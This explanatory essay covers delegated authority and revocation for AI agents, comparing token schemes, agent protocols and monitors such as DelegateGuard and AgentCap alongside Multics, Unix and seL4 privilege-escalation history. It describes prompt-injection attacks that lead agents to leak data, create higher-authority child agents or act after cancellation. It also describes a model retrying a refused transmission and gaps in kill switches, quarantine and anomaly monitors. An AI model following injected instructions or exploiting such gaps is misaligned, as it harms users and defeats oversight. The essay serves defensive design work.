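The formatter can't remove "operation = read" without *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. If it changes the text of a restriction, the service's result no longer matches. It can add a third restriction, but the service requires every restriction to hold. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* explains that additions can therefore only weaken a token. If the formatter added "month = October", for example, the token would stop working.

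The invoice agent must keep its earlier tokens private. If it forwards its whole conversation to the formatter and that conversation contains *s*₀, the formatter can discard both restrictions.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires *K* and anyone who has *K* can create any token. This is a problem when several organizations need to verify the same chain. AgentCap uses public-key signatures instead, so a gateway can verify a token without being able to issue one. Birgisson and colleagues also outline a public-key version of macaroons.

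### Tokens for any holder and tokens for one

Ordinary macaroons are bearer tokens, as are Microsoft's AgentMesh credentials, which are valid for 15 minutes by default. Anyone who has a copy of a bearer token can use it. This makes delegation convenient because the recipient doesn't need to register, but it also means that if the recipient leaks the token, others can use it.

A bound token works only for a particular holder. The token may contain a fingerprint of the holder's public key, and the holder must prove that it has the matching private key. AgentCap binds each token to an agent and a session. In controlled tests by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

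The holder of a macaroon can turn it into a bound token when passing it on. Madden's slides *Macaroons* (2024) list the OAuth field for a holder's key among the restrictions a macaroon can carry. (OAuth is the most common standard for giving one online service limited access to another.) The invoice agent could add a restriction naming the formatter's key, so that a stolen copy would be useless without that key.

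Binding a token to a key protects against theft but not against a confused deputy. If a hidden instruction makes the formatter misuse its own token, the request still passes because the formatter has the right key. The private key, like any other secret, has to stay out of the model's text.

### What agent protocols support

Agents from different companies need a shared format for these permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Neither defines how authority should narrow as it passes along a chain of agents.

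The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, bases its optional authorization on OAuth. A separate authorization server issues short-lived tokens, each for one MCP server, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. The MCP server checks that the token is meant for it and covers the request, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Someone who steals a token can still use it, but only on that server.

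An MCP agent that needs more access during a task can request additional scopes, which are OAuth's named permissions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the July version of MCP the agent should keep the scopes it requested earlier. Its authority therefore tends to grow during a long task, even if it started with only what it needed.

A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, describes how an A2A agent can pause mid-task to request authorization. If the formatter needs access to another folder, it can pause and request it. The invoice agent can then pause its own task, and the request eventually reaches the clerk.

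The A2A protocol doesn't define what the clerk's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Its only guidance is that agents shouldn't assume the approval extends to later messages in the same task. An A2A request also has no field that names the operation. The receiving agent works it out from ordinary text, so a monitor between two agents has no operation name to compare with its policy.

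AGNTCY suggests adding a field in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration must only narrow what the caller could already do. If the receiving agent treated it as proof of permission, a caller could gain authority by declaring an operation it wasn't allowed to perform.

| Need | Support in August 2026, according to AGNTCY |
|---|---|
| Verify who published an agent | A2A's signed agent descriptions; AGNTCY's identity badges |
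| Allow or deny an agent's use of a named tool | AGNTCY's policies |
| Ask for approval during a task | A2A |
| Tie a permission to one task | Not standardized |
| Narrow a permission at every step | Not standardized |

AGNTCY has published a sample of the kind of token it wants. The token lists the user, two agents in the delegation chain, the holder's key, the task and the only permitted action, which is restarting one service. AGNTCY's software doesn't issue such tokens yet.

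Several people have sent proposals to the IETF. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) would add delegation chains and proof of key possession to OAuth, but the draft expired in August. *A2A Trust* (September 2026) notes that no current standard defines how a service can check that a newly created agent hasn't gained extra authority during delegation. For now, a company that wants authority to narrow at each step has to build or buy a system that does this, and its partners may not be able to verify the result.

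### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested delegation in five office workflows: sorting e-mail, scheduling meetings, summarizing contracts, reviewing code and writing customer notes. They planted hostile instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. The instructions were to send data outside, create a child agent with greater authority, or act after the user had cancelled the task. Combining the five workflows, three locations and three goals gave 45 attack cases.

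Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the harmful action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. DelegateGuard blocked every one before it ran. This was expected, because each action used a destination, a right or a cancelled grant that the rules exclude. The test confirms that the software follows its rules. The high number of proposals is weak evidence of how current models behave, since both models are more than two years old.

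A longer, more realistic test with Qwen2.5-7B let the agents exchange messages freely and revise their plan after a refusal. The researchers ran 90 workflows, half of them under attack, and the model proposed 102 harmful actions. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. With DelegateGuard, all 45 runs without an attack finished their tasks. In one e-mail run, the model repeated the forbidden transmission right after a refusal, and the monitor refused it again.

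In a related test, a fixed list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard against 26 attacks designed to probe the limits of each defence, with each leaking three times. DelegateGuard did better on ten other actions, all of which the list allowed. In five of these, an agent sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination, and in the other five it acted after the user had cancelled the task.

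The results also depend on the first grant in the chain. When the researchers added one outside web address to that grant, as someone might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Every later grant was still no wider than its parent, but the first one already allowed too much access.

### Why the code reviews still leaked

All nine remaining leaks happened in code review. That workflow had nine attacked runs, one for each combination of three agent arrangements and three locations for the hostile text, and every one leaked. The rate of 0.20 therefore reflects a weakness in one of the five workflows and isn't a general estimate of how often DelegateGuard fails.

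In the code-review workflow, an agent handles details of a security flaw that is not yet public and posts a comment on the code. Outsiders can read the comment. A hostile instruction can make the agent include those details in the comment, which goes to the destination the user approved.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this problem affects any monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. Their Proposition 1 concerns a destination *s* that is both authorized and visible to an attacker. The monitor's decision is a function

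*f*(*h*, *p*, *o*, *L*, *s*),

where *h* is the agent, *p* the purpose, *o* the operation and *L* the set of data labels. The history of the grant also matters, but it stays the same throughout the argument.

1. Because *s* is authorized, the monitor allows some harmless message *m* with these values.
2. Replace *m* with a message *m′* that contains the secret, and leave everything else unchanged.
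3. The function doesn't depend on the message, so its result is the same and the monitor allows *m′*.
4. The attacker reads *m′* at *s*.

The proof assumes that both messages have the same labels. If the secret had a label that the grant didn't cover and the agent couldn't remove, the monitor would block the message. But the code reviewer's grant covers data about the flaw, because the reviewer's job involves that data. In some of the tests, the agents also declared their own labels, so a compromised agent could leave one out.

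The argument applies equally to rings, because a ring check doesn't look at the message either.

The researchers tested a filter that blocked any message containing a known secret. It stopped all the leaks in the 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, in which the agent was supposed to send the secret to the user or an internal record. They recommend using capabilities to control which destinations an agent can reach, and adding content checks for destinations that outsiders can see.

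Limiting what a message can contain also reduces how much an agent can leak. Suppose the formatter sends suppliers a notice about each bill. If it writes the notice freely, it could include another supplier's prices. If an ordinary program writes the notice and the formatter chooses only "paid" or "on hold", each notice can reveal at most one bit of information. In general, a choice among *n* fixed messages reveals at most log₂ *n* bits.

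### When harmless permissions combine

Two agents can together cause harm that neither could cause alone. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read quarterly revenue figures and asks a second agent to chart them. The second agent uses an outside service to draw the chart, so the figures leave the company even though each agent stayed within its own permissions.

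The invoice company could make the same mistake by letting the formatter use an outside charting service. Of the two agents, only the invoice agent can read payment records and only the formatter can contact the service. Once the invoice agent sends the formatter a message containing the payments, the formatter can send them to the service. Rules that compare each child with its parent don't detect this, because each child may have less authority than the parent even when their combined authority matches the parent's.

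AgentCap's rule against combining sensitive data with an outside channel could stop the charting leak, but only if the check covers both agents' tokens. It would still miss two agents that work in separate sessions and share a file.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's program, which searches AgentCap's policies for contradictions, also looks for pairs of permissions that are dangerous together. It found that a customer service policy with eight kinds of permission prohibited six of the 28 possible pairs, and that none of the rest joined sensitive data to an outside channel. For a banking policy with 11 kinds, it checked 55 pairs, found that the policy prohibited nine, and confirmed that all six intended workflows remained possible.

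Some harm requires three permissions together. If a policy author forbids a combination of three permission groups, AgentCap bans every pair among them, so an agent that could safely hold any two of the groups can hold only one.

DelegateGuard tracks the data instead. It treats a message from one agent to another as a transmission, and the payment records keep their label when they are passed on. If the formatter's grant for the charting service doesn't cover that label, the monitor blocks the upload. The company can then let the formatter chart public data and keep the payment records inside the company. This works only while the labels are accurate, which is hard to ensure once a model has rewritten the text.

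AgentCap's condition *b′* ≤ *b* keeps each child's call budget within its parent's but doesn't limit the children's combined budget. By itself, it would let a parent with one payment left give one payment each to three children. To prevent this, the gateway would have to deduct every child's calls from a shared total. Siddique describes a limit of this kind in Microsoft's toolkit. When three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls in a minute, the toolkit slows them down because their total of 105 exceeds the limit of 100.

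Permission to change another agent is the most dangerous permission to combine with others, because it can give the holder all of that agent's authority. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers used a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. If the formatter can edit the invoice agent's instructions or code, the company should treat the formatter as able to pay bills, even if its own grant doesn't include access to the bank.

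## Taking authority back

A company sometimes needs to withdraw authority before an agent has finished using it. The clerk may cancel the monthly report, or a supplier may turn out to be a fraud. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, but an agent that can't refer the problem to someone carries on. Something outside the agent therefore has to stop it.

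With tiers, an administrator can lower the agent's level. Whether capability systems could withdraw authority at all was in dispute for decades.

### Whether a capability can be withdrawn

The objection starts from the fact that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource. The program also needs nothing else to use the resource. Miller and Shapiro quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell's 2001 conclusion that in such systems "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

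Redell (1974) had already proposed a solution in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*. He expected the public to share large computers like the electricity supply, and to rent and sublet information on them. He wanted holders to be able to pass rights on freely and owners to be able to withdraw them later, for example when an employee left a company or a renter fell behind on payments.

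The owner keeps the real capability and hands over a forwarder, a small object that passes requests on until the owner switches it off. Miller and Shapiro call this pattern the caretaker. In JavaScript, a version for the company's payment records could look like this:

```
function makeRevocable(records) {
  let target = records;
  return {
    forwarder: {
      read(month) {
        if (target === null) throw new Error("Access withdrawn");
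        return target.read(month);
      }
    },
    revoke() { target = null; }
  };
}
```

The clerk gives `forwarder` to the invoice agent's tools and keeps `revoke`. After the clerk calls `revoke`, the tools still hold the forwarder, but it no longer passes on requests. Miller and Shapiro's version forwards any kind of request, so the same few lines of code work for a mailbox or a ledger.

Switching off the forwarder also cuts off every agent that received it later. The invoice agent never had the records themselves, so it can give the formatting agent only the forwarder. One call to `revoke` cuts off both agents, and the clerk doesn't need to know that the formatting agent exists. If the invoice agent puts its own forwarder in front of the clerk's and passes that on instead, it can cut off the formatting agent and keep its own access.

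Miller and Shapiro acknowledge a gap in this simple version. If the records object ever returns a direct reference to itself, the agent can still use that reference after the clerk switches off the forwarder. A membrane closes the gap if all its wrappers share one switch, because the clerk can then disable everything the agent obtained through the forwarder with that switch.

Miller and Shapiro attribute the disagreement to the difference between permission and authority. The agent keeps its permission to call the forwarder but loses its authority over the records. Chander and colleagues had analysed only permissions, which stay the same.

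The objection does hold for some designs. Miller and colleagues point out that a forwarder must be both a resource that others can use and a program that holds its own capabilities. In the model they call "capabilities as keys", resources can't hold keys, so nobody can build a forwarder. Many agent tokens are close to keys because they are signed text. A token can't forward anything, so withdrawing it requires the service that accepts it, or a program in front of that service, to check whether it is still valid.

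### What forwarding costs

The clerk has to create the forwarder before giving the agent's tools access to the records. If the tools already have a direct reference, a forwarder created later has no effect on it. The clerk also needs a separate forwarder for each grant that might need withdrawing on its own, and has to keep track of the switches.

Like any wrapper, a forwarder also adds a step to every request. Within one computer, capabilities are probably not inherently slower if caches are fast, according to *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, another chapter of Levy's book. But an agent's forwarder may run on another machine, which adds a network trip. If that machine fails, every agent that uses the forwarder loses the access it provided.

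Deleting the resource also ends everyone's access, but that access may return if the system reuses identifiers. Levy's chapter describes machines that could reuse a deleted object's number for a new object, which an old capability could then open. The Hydra system avoided this with 64-bit identifiers, which would take more than five million years to run out at 100 new objects a millisecond. Names are easier to reuse. If the company deletes a reports folder and later creates another with the same name, an old token that identifies the folder by name may work again.

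### Four methods compared

Besides switching off a forwarder, a company can demote the agent, let its permission expire, or keep a list of withdrawn permissions that a program checks at each use.

| Method | When it takes effect | What it withdraws | Whether it reaches sub-agents | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | At the next check after the tier changes | Every right the lower tier lacks | Only if the system demotes them too | The agent keeps its last recorded tier |
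| Expiry | At a time fixed in advance | One grant | Yes, if no grant can outlast its parent | Still works, since the checker needs only a clock |
| Revocation list | At the next use after the checker gets the new list | One grant | Yes, if the checker looks up every ancestor | The checker must refuse everything or rely on an old list |
| Forwarder | At the next use | Everything that goes through the forwarder | Yes, if their access goes through it | Still works if the grantor can reach the forwarder |

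Expiry is the only method that works when nobody notices a problem or the clerk is away, but it is slow. If the clerk decides to withdraw a token at a random moment in its lifetime *T*, the token stays valid for another *T*/2 on average and for *T* at worst. With one-hour tokens, the average delay is 30 minutes.

A token lifetime of 30 seconds reduces the average delay to 15 seconds but makes the agent more dependent on the issuer. Over an eight-hour day, the agent needs 960 tokens instead of eight, and if the issuing server fails, the agent has to stop within 30 seconds. Expiry therefore lets a checker work without the issuer only until the agent needs its next token.

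A revocation list can cancel a token before it expires. If the checker fetches a new copy of the list every *p* seconds, a revoked token works for at most *p* more seconds, or until it expires if that comes first.

AgentCap uses both methods. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gateway checks every link in the chain for revocation each time it verifies a delegated token, rather than relying on an earlier result. Verifying a chain of three delegations takes about 0.15 milliseconds, so skipping the check would save little time.

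### Demotion, quarantine and the kill switch in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's draft ring specification recommends demoting an agent when its trust score no longer qualifies it for its ring. Demotion by score can be slow, and policy violations alone may never push an agent below Ring 2. If the effective score is the trust score divided by 1,000, an agent with no compliance points and full marks on everything else still scores 0.65, above the 0.60 that Ring 2 requires.

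Temporary elevation has a firmer limit, five minutes by default and an hour at most, and an operator can end it early. But the draft relies on the software to call a function named `tick()` regularly to find and end expired elevations. The draft sets no interval for these calls, so an elevation may last somewhat longer than its limit.

The toolkit also has a detector that can block an agent without waiting for its score to fall. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial, gives the formula:

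anomaly score = (actual call rate ÷ expected call rate) × max(*g*, 1),

where *g* is the number of rings between the agent and the more privileged ring it is calling. At a score of 10, a circuit breaker blocks the agent until an operator resets it.

The tutorial's sample program expects ten calls a second, averaged over a minute, and counts only calls that pass the rate limits. With the default limits, a Ring 1 agent can average at most about 52 calls a second, which gives a score of 5.2. The highest scores for Rings 2 and 3 are about 4.1 and 1.6. All these scores are too low to trip the sample's breaker. A company can fix this by lowering the expected rate, but the formula still mainly measures speed, so an invoice agent that pays one stranger at its usual pace looks normal.

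Quarantine is meant to isolate a misbehaving agent, for five minutes by default. The draft acknowledges that Microsoft's reference implementation records the quarantine but doesn't enforce it. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent listed as quarantined has stopped.

The kill switch has a similar problem. To stop an agent, it runs a callback, which is code that the company has registered for this purpose. If there is no callback, or if the callback fails or takes longer than five seconds, the draft requires the software to record the kill with `terminated = false`, meaning that someone tried to kill the agent but it may still be running. The draft also has the software remove the agent from the kill switch after a failed attempt, so there may be no callback to run on a second attempt.

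The first example in Microsoft's tutorial creates a kill switch, registers no callback, uses the switch on an agent and reports that the agent is terminated. But under the draft, the same steps would produce `terminated = false`, a field missing from the tutorial's description of the kill record. Anyone using the switch should confirm separately that the process has ended, and also withdraw the agent's credentials.

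The draft and the tutorial also differ on what happens to an agent's unfinished work. In the draft, the system tries to hand the work to a substitute agent, while in the public preview it reverses the work. Reversal is safer if the agent was following a hidden instruction, because a substitute could inherit the fraudulent payment along with the rest of the job.

### How AgentCap withdraws trust

AgentCap lowers an agent's trust not only after a refused request but also after a completed call that the company's software marks as suspicious. With the default settings, each such anomaly multiplies trust by 0.7:

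| Anomalies in a row | Trust | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.56 | New payment tokens, which require 0.8 in the sample policy |
| 2 | 0.392 | All authority to write |
| 3 | 0.274 | All remaining authority; AgentCap puts the agent in the sandbox |

An agent that already holds a payment token keeps it after the first anomaly, but the token expires within 30 seconds. At the lower thresholds, AgentCap revokes tokens, which also stops any sub-agent whose token derives from a revoked one.

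Trust returns much more slowly than it falls. Each normal outcome raises the trust score from *t* to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), which shrinks its distance from 1 by 1%. To get from 0.56 back to 0.8, the agent needs 79 normal outcomes in a row. If each waiting bill provides two, one for reading the message and one for looking up the supplier, the agent has to work through 40 bills before it can pay any of them.

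A dishonest supplier could exploit this without stealing anything. Three hidden lines that each provoke a refused request would put the invoice agent in the sandbox and stop all payments. More tolerant settings would make this harder but would give a compromised agent more attempts. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 configurations, which triggered the sandbox after one to ten anomalies. None blocked the legitimate request included in each trial, but the trials didn't measure how an agent performs over a long working day.

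As with Microsoft's score, misuse that nobody detects counts as a normal outcome, so it raises the agent's trust.

### Cancelling a task while a sub-agent is waiting

Suppose that at 10:00 the invoice agent asks the formatter for the monthly report and passes on the permissions the job needs. The formatter is busy, so the job waits in a queue. At 10:01 the clerk notices that the month's figures are wrong and cancels the whole task. At 10:04 the formatter reaches the job and starts work. Tran-Truong and colleagues designed DelegateGuard for this situation because many agent frameworks queue jobs this way.

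**Microsoft's rings.** Cancelling the task doesn't change the formatter's ring. The public preview places a sub-agent one ring below its parent, so the formatter of a Ring 1 invoice agent is in Ring 2. At 10:04 the ring check still lets it read the payments and save the report. Killing the invoice agent doesn't stop the formatter, because a kill applies to only one agent. The clerk's software has to find the formatter and kill it too, or close the session that both agents share. Under the draft, a session completes any operations in progress before it closes.

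Under AgentCap, if the clerk's software revokes the invoice agent's tokens at 10:01, the gateway refuses the formatter at 10:04 because the formatter's tokens derive from the invoice agent's. AgentCap's policy language ties revocation to falling trust, so the company has to set up its own software to revoke a task's tokens when the task is cancelled. If it forgets, a five-minute token issued at 10:00 still works at 10:04 and expires at 10:05.

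In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant descended from it. As a second safeguard, the monitor refuses any action if a grant above it in the chain is no longer active. The formatter therefore fails at 10:04 even if nobody remembers it is queued. When the researchers deliberately added an outside address to the first grant, DelegateGuard still blocked all 15 attacks that relied on a cancelled task. However, grants in the prototype don't expire, so if the cancellation never reaches the monitor, the formatter can still use its grant next week.

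If the clerk gave the invoice agent access through forwarders and switches them off at 10:01, the formatter gets an error at 10:04. The forwarders above have no time limit, so this method also fails if the clerk's instruction to switch them off gets lost.

| Design | The clerk's software revokes access at 10:01 | The instruction gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rings | Works only if it also stops or demotes the formatter | The formatter can work indefinitely |
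| AgentCap | The formatter can't start | The formatter can work until 10:05 |
| DelegateGuard | The formatter can't start | The formatter can work indefinitely |
| Forwarder | The formatter can't start | The formatter can work indefinitely |

A good design needs both cascading revocation, which is fast, and expiry, which ends access even if the revocation instruction fails. AgentCap has both, and Tran-Truong and colleagues note that a company could add expiry to DelegateGuard. Every design also works only if the formatter has no other route to the reports folder.

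### What revocation cannot undo

A check can stop only requests that have not yet reached it. If the gateway approves a payment at 10:00:59 and the clerk cancels the task a second later, the bank already has the request.

Cancelling an agent's access in the middle of a job can also leave the job half done. Suppose the agent has paid a supplier but loses access before anyone records the payment. The next agent to pick up the bill may pay it again. A trusted code that identifies each payment, which ScopeGate requires, would let the bank recognize the duplicate.

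Information is the hardest thing to take back. Miller and Shapiro distinguish between references, which a program must receive from someone, and data, which it can use as soon as it knows them. Switching off the forwarder after the formatter has read November's payments stops the formatter from reading December's, but doesn't remove November's figures from its memory. If the formatter has sent those figures to an outside charting service, the company can only ask the service to delete them.

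Some arrangements outlast the authority that created them. If an agent sets up a monthly transfer and then loses its access, the bank will keep making the transfer. After revoking the agent's authority, someone has to look for scheduled payments, changed account numbers and new passwords.

Microsoft's toolkit tries to reverse some of this damage. A developer can pair a step with an undo operation, and if a later step fails, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order. The documentation's example creates a draft e-mail, which is easy to delete, but no undo operation can recall a message that a supplier has already read. If undoing fails, the toolkit lowers the agent's reputation score, but this doesn't recover any lost money. A program other than the agent must also have the authority to undo steps, because otherwise revoking the agent's authority would prevent the repair.

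The company can make revocation more useful by delaying actions that it can't reverse. If the payment program holds each transfer until the end of the day, the clerk has several hours to notice a changed account number and cancel the payment before the money leaves.

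## What operating-system history shows about privilege escalation

Tiers and capabilities for AI agents are too new to have been attacked for long. Operating systems have used rings and capabilities since the 1960s, so attackers have had decades to look for ways to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a machine. Most of the record of these attacks concerns systems built on rings or on two privilege levels. Few people have used capability systems, and much of the evidence for them consists of estimates.

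### How two officers broke into Multics

The US Air Force wanted staff with Secret and Top Secret clearances to share one Multics computer at the Pentagon. Honeywell at first declined to strengthen the system because it considered Multics secure enough, so two Air Force officers set out to test it. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes their work between March 1972 and June 1973. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints the report with a commentary.

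The project had less than half of one person's working time, and its goal was to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. The officers bought ordinary computer time at MIT and used no privileged account there. They tried their attacks first on an Air Force machine, because a crash at MIT might have given them away. Both machines were the older HIS 645, which enforced the rings in software.

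| Flaw | What went wrong | Hours to find, confirm and exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Execute instruction | The processor skipped its access check for one unusual arrangement of instructions | 73 |
| Argument validation | Ring 0 approved a pointer that later led somewhere else | 30 |
| Master mode transfer | Privileged code in the user's ring trusted an address that the user could set | 2.5 (confirmed only) |
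| Unlocked stack base | Privileged code assumed that a register still pointed to a safe area | 88.5 |

The argument-validation attack made ring 0 a confused deputy:

1. The attacker called a ring 0 procedure and supplied a pointer that changed each time the machine followed it.
2. The checking routine followed the pointer to a location that the attacker was allowed to change, so it approved the call.
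3. The ring 0 procedure followed the same pointer, which now led to data that only ring 0 could change, and wrote there.

The designers had reserved master mode, a processor state without access checks, for ring 0. The routine that reported errors to users needed master mode, but crossing into ring 0 and back was slow, so they moved the routine into the users' ring. A caller could then make it jump to almost any privileged instruction.

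Once the officers could write to protected memory, they changed the record of their user identity. Multics then treated them as any user they chose, including the system administrator, and applied that user's entries in the access lists. They could also reset files' last-modified dates. By Karger and Schell's conservative estimate, all this took 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time, and a recent graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics could have done it.

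### What the ring hardware fixed

Honeywell's next machine, the HIS 6180, had the ring hardware that Schroeder and Saltzer designed. It made the software attacks on the older machine impossible. A brief look at the new system still revealed several flaws, any one of which gave access to all the information in it.

In one case, the Multics software hadn't recorded how many gates each privileged segment had, so the processor let a user's program jump into the middle of a privileged procedure.

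Another flaw let ordinary users call the administrators' gate, whose procedures could shut down the system or alter ring 0's data. An access list restricted who could use this gate, and the descriptor that Multics created from the list blocked everyone else. But the system also kept a second, unrestricted descriptor for the same gate, left over from startup, so any user could call the gate by that descriptor's number. The officers found, confirmed and exploited this flaw in under five hours. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by printing an unauthorized message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974.

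The officers also secretly added a harmless change to the Multics software at MIT to see whether a hidden entrance could spread. Honeywell distributed it to the Pentagon with the rest of the system. Nobody noticed it until about a year after the report came out, when an audit at General Motors found an odd error code.

Each of these flaws was a mistake in the hardware or software that implemented nested privileges, so none of them shows that nesting privileges is a bad idea. Karger and Schell judged Multics significantly better than its competitors and wanted to use rings to protect a much smaller core. But they warned that "ring hardware by itself does not make the system secure". According to slides from UC Riverside, Multics had about 54,000 lines of code, which was too much to verify formally. A project to build a smaller core was going well when the Air Force ended its computer security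 work in August 1976.

### Unix programs that borrow root's authority

Unix kept two processor levels and one all-powerful account, root. Ordinary users sometimes need a small part of root's power, such as to change their own password in a file that holds everyone's. Unix provides this through the setuid setting, which makes a program run with its owner's rights instead of those of the person who starts it.

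A setuid program owned by root works much like a Multics gate. A caller with few rights starts code with many rights, and that code has to check everything the caller can influence, including the command's arguments, the files already open and the environment variables (named settings that every program receives). The processor doesn't record which of these came from the caller.

The Linux program `pkexec`, which lets approved users run a command as root, had a privilege escalation flaw from 2009 until January 2022. Its code relied on always receiving at least one argument, its own name. If a caller supplied none, `pkexec` read and overwrote the memory just past the empty list, where Linux stores the environment variables. An attacker could use this to restore a dangerous variable that Linux normally removes before a setuid program starts, and make `pkexec` load the attacker's code as root.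 Any local user could take over a machine this way, including those not approved to run commands as root.

The bug did so much harm because `pkexec` held all of root's authority before it had checked whether the caller was authorized. A similar bug in a password program that held only a capability to change one user's entry could damage only that entry, though the programmer would still have to give the program the capability for the right entry.

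### Why one kernel flaw can give up everything

Code in ring 0 can change both the tables that define each program's memory and the record of which user the program runs as. An attacker who controls any of this code therefore doesn't need to defeat the other protections one at a time. If the invoice company gives each agent its own Linux account, a flaw in a network card driver, which runs in ring 0, may let one agent act as any of the others.

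Linux, Windows and macOS run most of their services in the kernel, including file systems, network software and device drivers. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) put Linux at 26 million lines of code and Windows at 60 to 65 million. At an optimistic rate of half a bug per thousand lines, Linux would have had about 13,000 bugs and Windows about 30,000. Most bugs are no use to an attacker, but a single exploitable one is enough to compromise the kernel.

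The alternative is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions in the privileged mode and runs each service as a separate program. A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose a system has *n* services, and each has an independent probability *p* of a usable flaw in a given year. If all the services share the kernel, the attacker gets the whole system with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

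Suppose 50 services all run with full privileges, and each independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is 64%. Since any one compromise gives the attacker control of all 50, the attacker gains control of about 32 services on average (50 × 0.64). If each service is confined to its own rights, the system has just as many flaws, but the average falls to one service (50 × 0.02) because each flaw exposes only the service it is in.

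A microkernel can contain an attack on one service only if the services have little authority over one another. If a confined disk driver can rewrite every program on the disk, an attacker who takes over the driver may still reach everything. The microkernel must also be sound, because a flaw there would expose the whole system.

### The Linux flags called "capabilities"

Linux can divide root's power among about 40 flags, which its developers call capabilities. A program might have the flag for setting the clock but not the one for changing file ownership. Each flag covers a kind of operation, not a particular resource, so the flags are closer to roles than to unforgeable references. A program that holds a flag uses it automatically whenever an operation requires it.

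Some flags limit a program well. The one that lets a web server use the standard web port gives an attacker little else. Others lead back to full control unless some further mechanism blocks the route:

| Flag | What it permits | Route to full control |
|---|---|---|
| `CAP_SYS_MODULE` | Load code into the kernel | The new code runs in ring 0 |
| `CAP_SETUID` | Switch to any user account | Switch to root |
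| `CAP_CHOWN` | Change the owner of any file | Take over the password file and edit it |
| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Inspect and alter other running programs | Take control of one that runs as root |

`CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many unrelated tasks, from mounting disks to configuring devices, that it is nearly equivalent to root. The number of flags a program has is therefore a poor measure of its authority, since a program with one flag may have more authority than a program with ten.

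The kernel also has to check the right flag in every place that needs it. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases where it didn't. A storage driver didn't check for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, so a root program that had given up all its flags could still add and remove storage devices. In another driver, the same missing check let an ordinary user end other people's connections to network storage.

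In an object-capability system, a program cannot send requests to the storage device without a reference to it, so a forgotten check does less harm. The system's developers can still mistakenly give the reference to a program that shouldn't have it.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

KeyKOS, the system built by Hardy's group, entered commercial use on IBM mainframes in 1983. Shapiro's EROS, a successor for PCs, followed in the 1990s. Both showed that a complete operating system could run on capabilities, but neither had enough users to produce a record of attacks comparable to Unix's.

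seL4 is a later microkernel that controls access with capabilities and has about 9,000 lines of code. Its developers proved mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the code does what its specification requires. This rules out whole classes of programming error in the kernel, including both the kind of pointer mistake that Karger and Schell exploited and accidental failure to check a capability. Further proofs show that a correctly configured system enforces integrity and confidentiality, so programs can't change or read data unless their capabilities allow it.

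The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as specified and that the system starts up correctly. They don't rule out every timing leak. They also don't show that whoever configured the system granted the right capabilities. For example, seL4 would protect a capability to pay anyone just as well as a narrower one.

The proofs were feasible because seL4 is small. microkerneldude's *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog, says the original verification took about 12 person-years and estimates that the effort grows with the square of the code size. Linux in 2018 was about 2,900 times as large as seL4, so by that rule, verifying it would have taken about 100 million person-years. The rule is unreliable that far beyond the data, but it explains why Heiser calls verifying Linux "completely out of the question".

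### Critical Linux flaws on a microkernel

Biggs and colleagues studied how all 115 Linux flaws rated critical by the standard scoring system as of late 2017 would have affected a system built like seL4. They imagined an operating system that provided all of Linux's functions as separate services on seL4, and an important application that needed the network, the disk and the screen. Two of the researchers judged each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws lacked enough information to classify.

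| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| None, on any well-designed microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| A service it uses can stop working | 19 | 17% |
| Some of its data can leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A specially made network packet could overwrite the driver's memory, and because Linux runs the driver in the kernel, the attacker might then control the machine. On the microkernel, the attacker would gain only the driver's few rights, and the application doesn't use that driver.

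A flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver gave attackers access to an internal connection they could use to replace the phone's startup code. The replacement would run before the kernel, so even a verified kernel could not stop it.

In the headline result, 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, but that figure includes 43 that could still expose or corrupt the application's data, which may be what an attacker wants. A more cautious reading is that the design would eliminate 40% of the flaws and limit the effect of another 17% to the loss of a service. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

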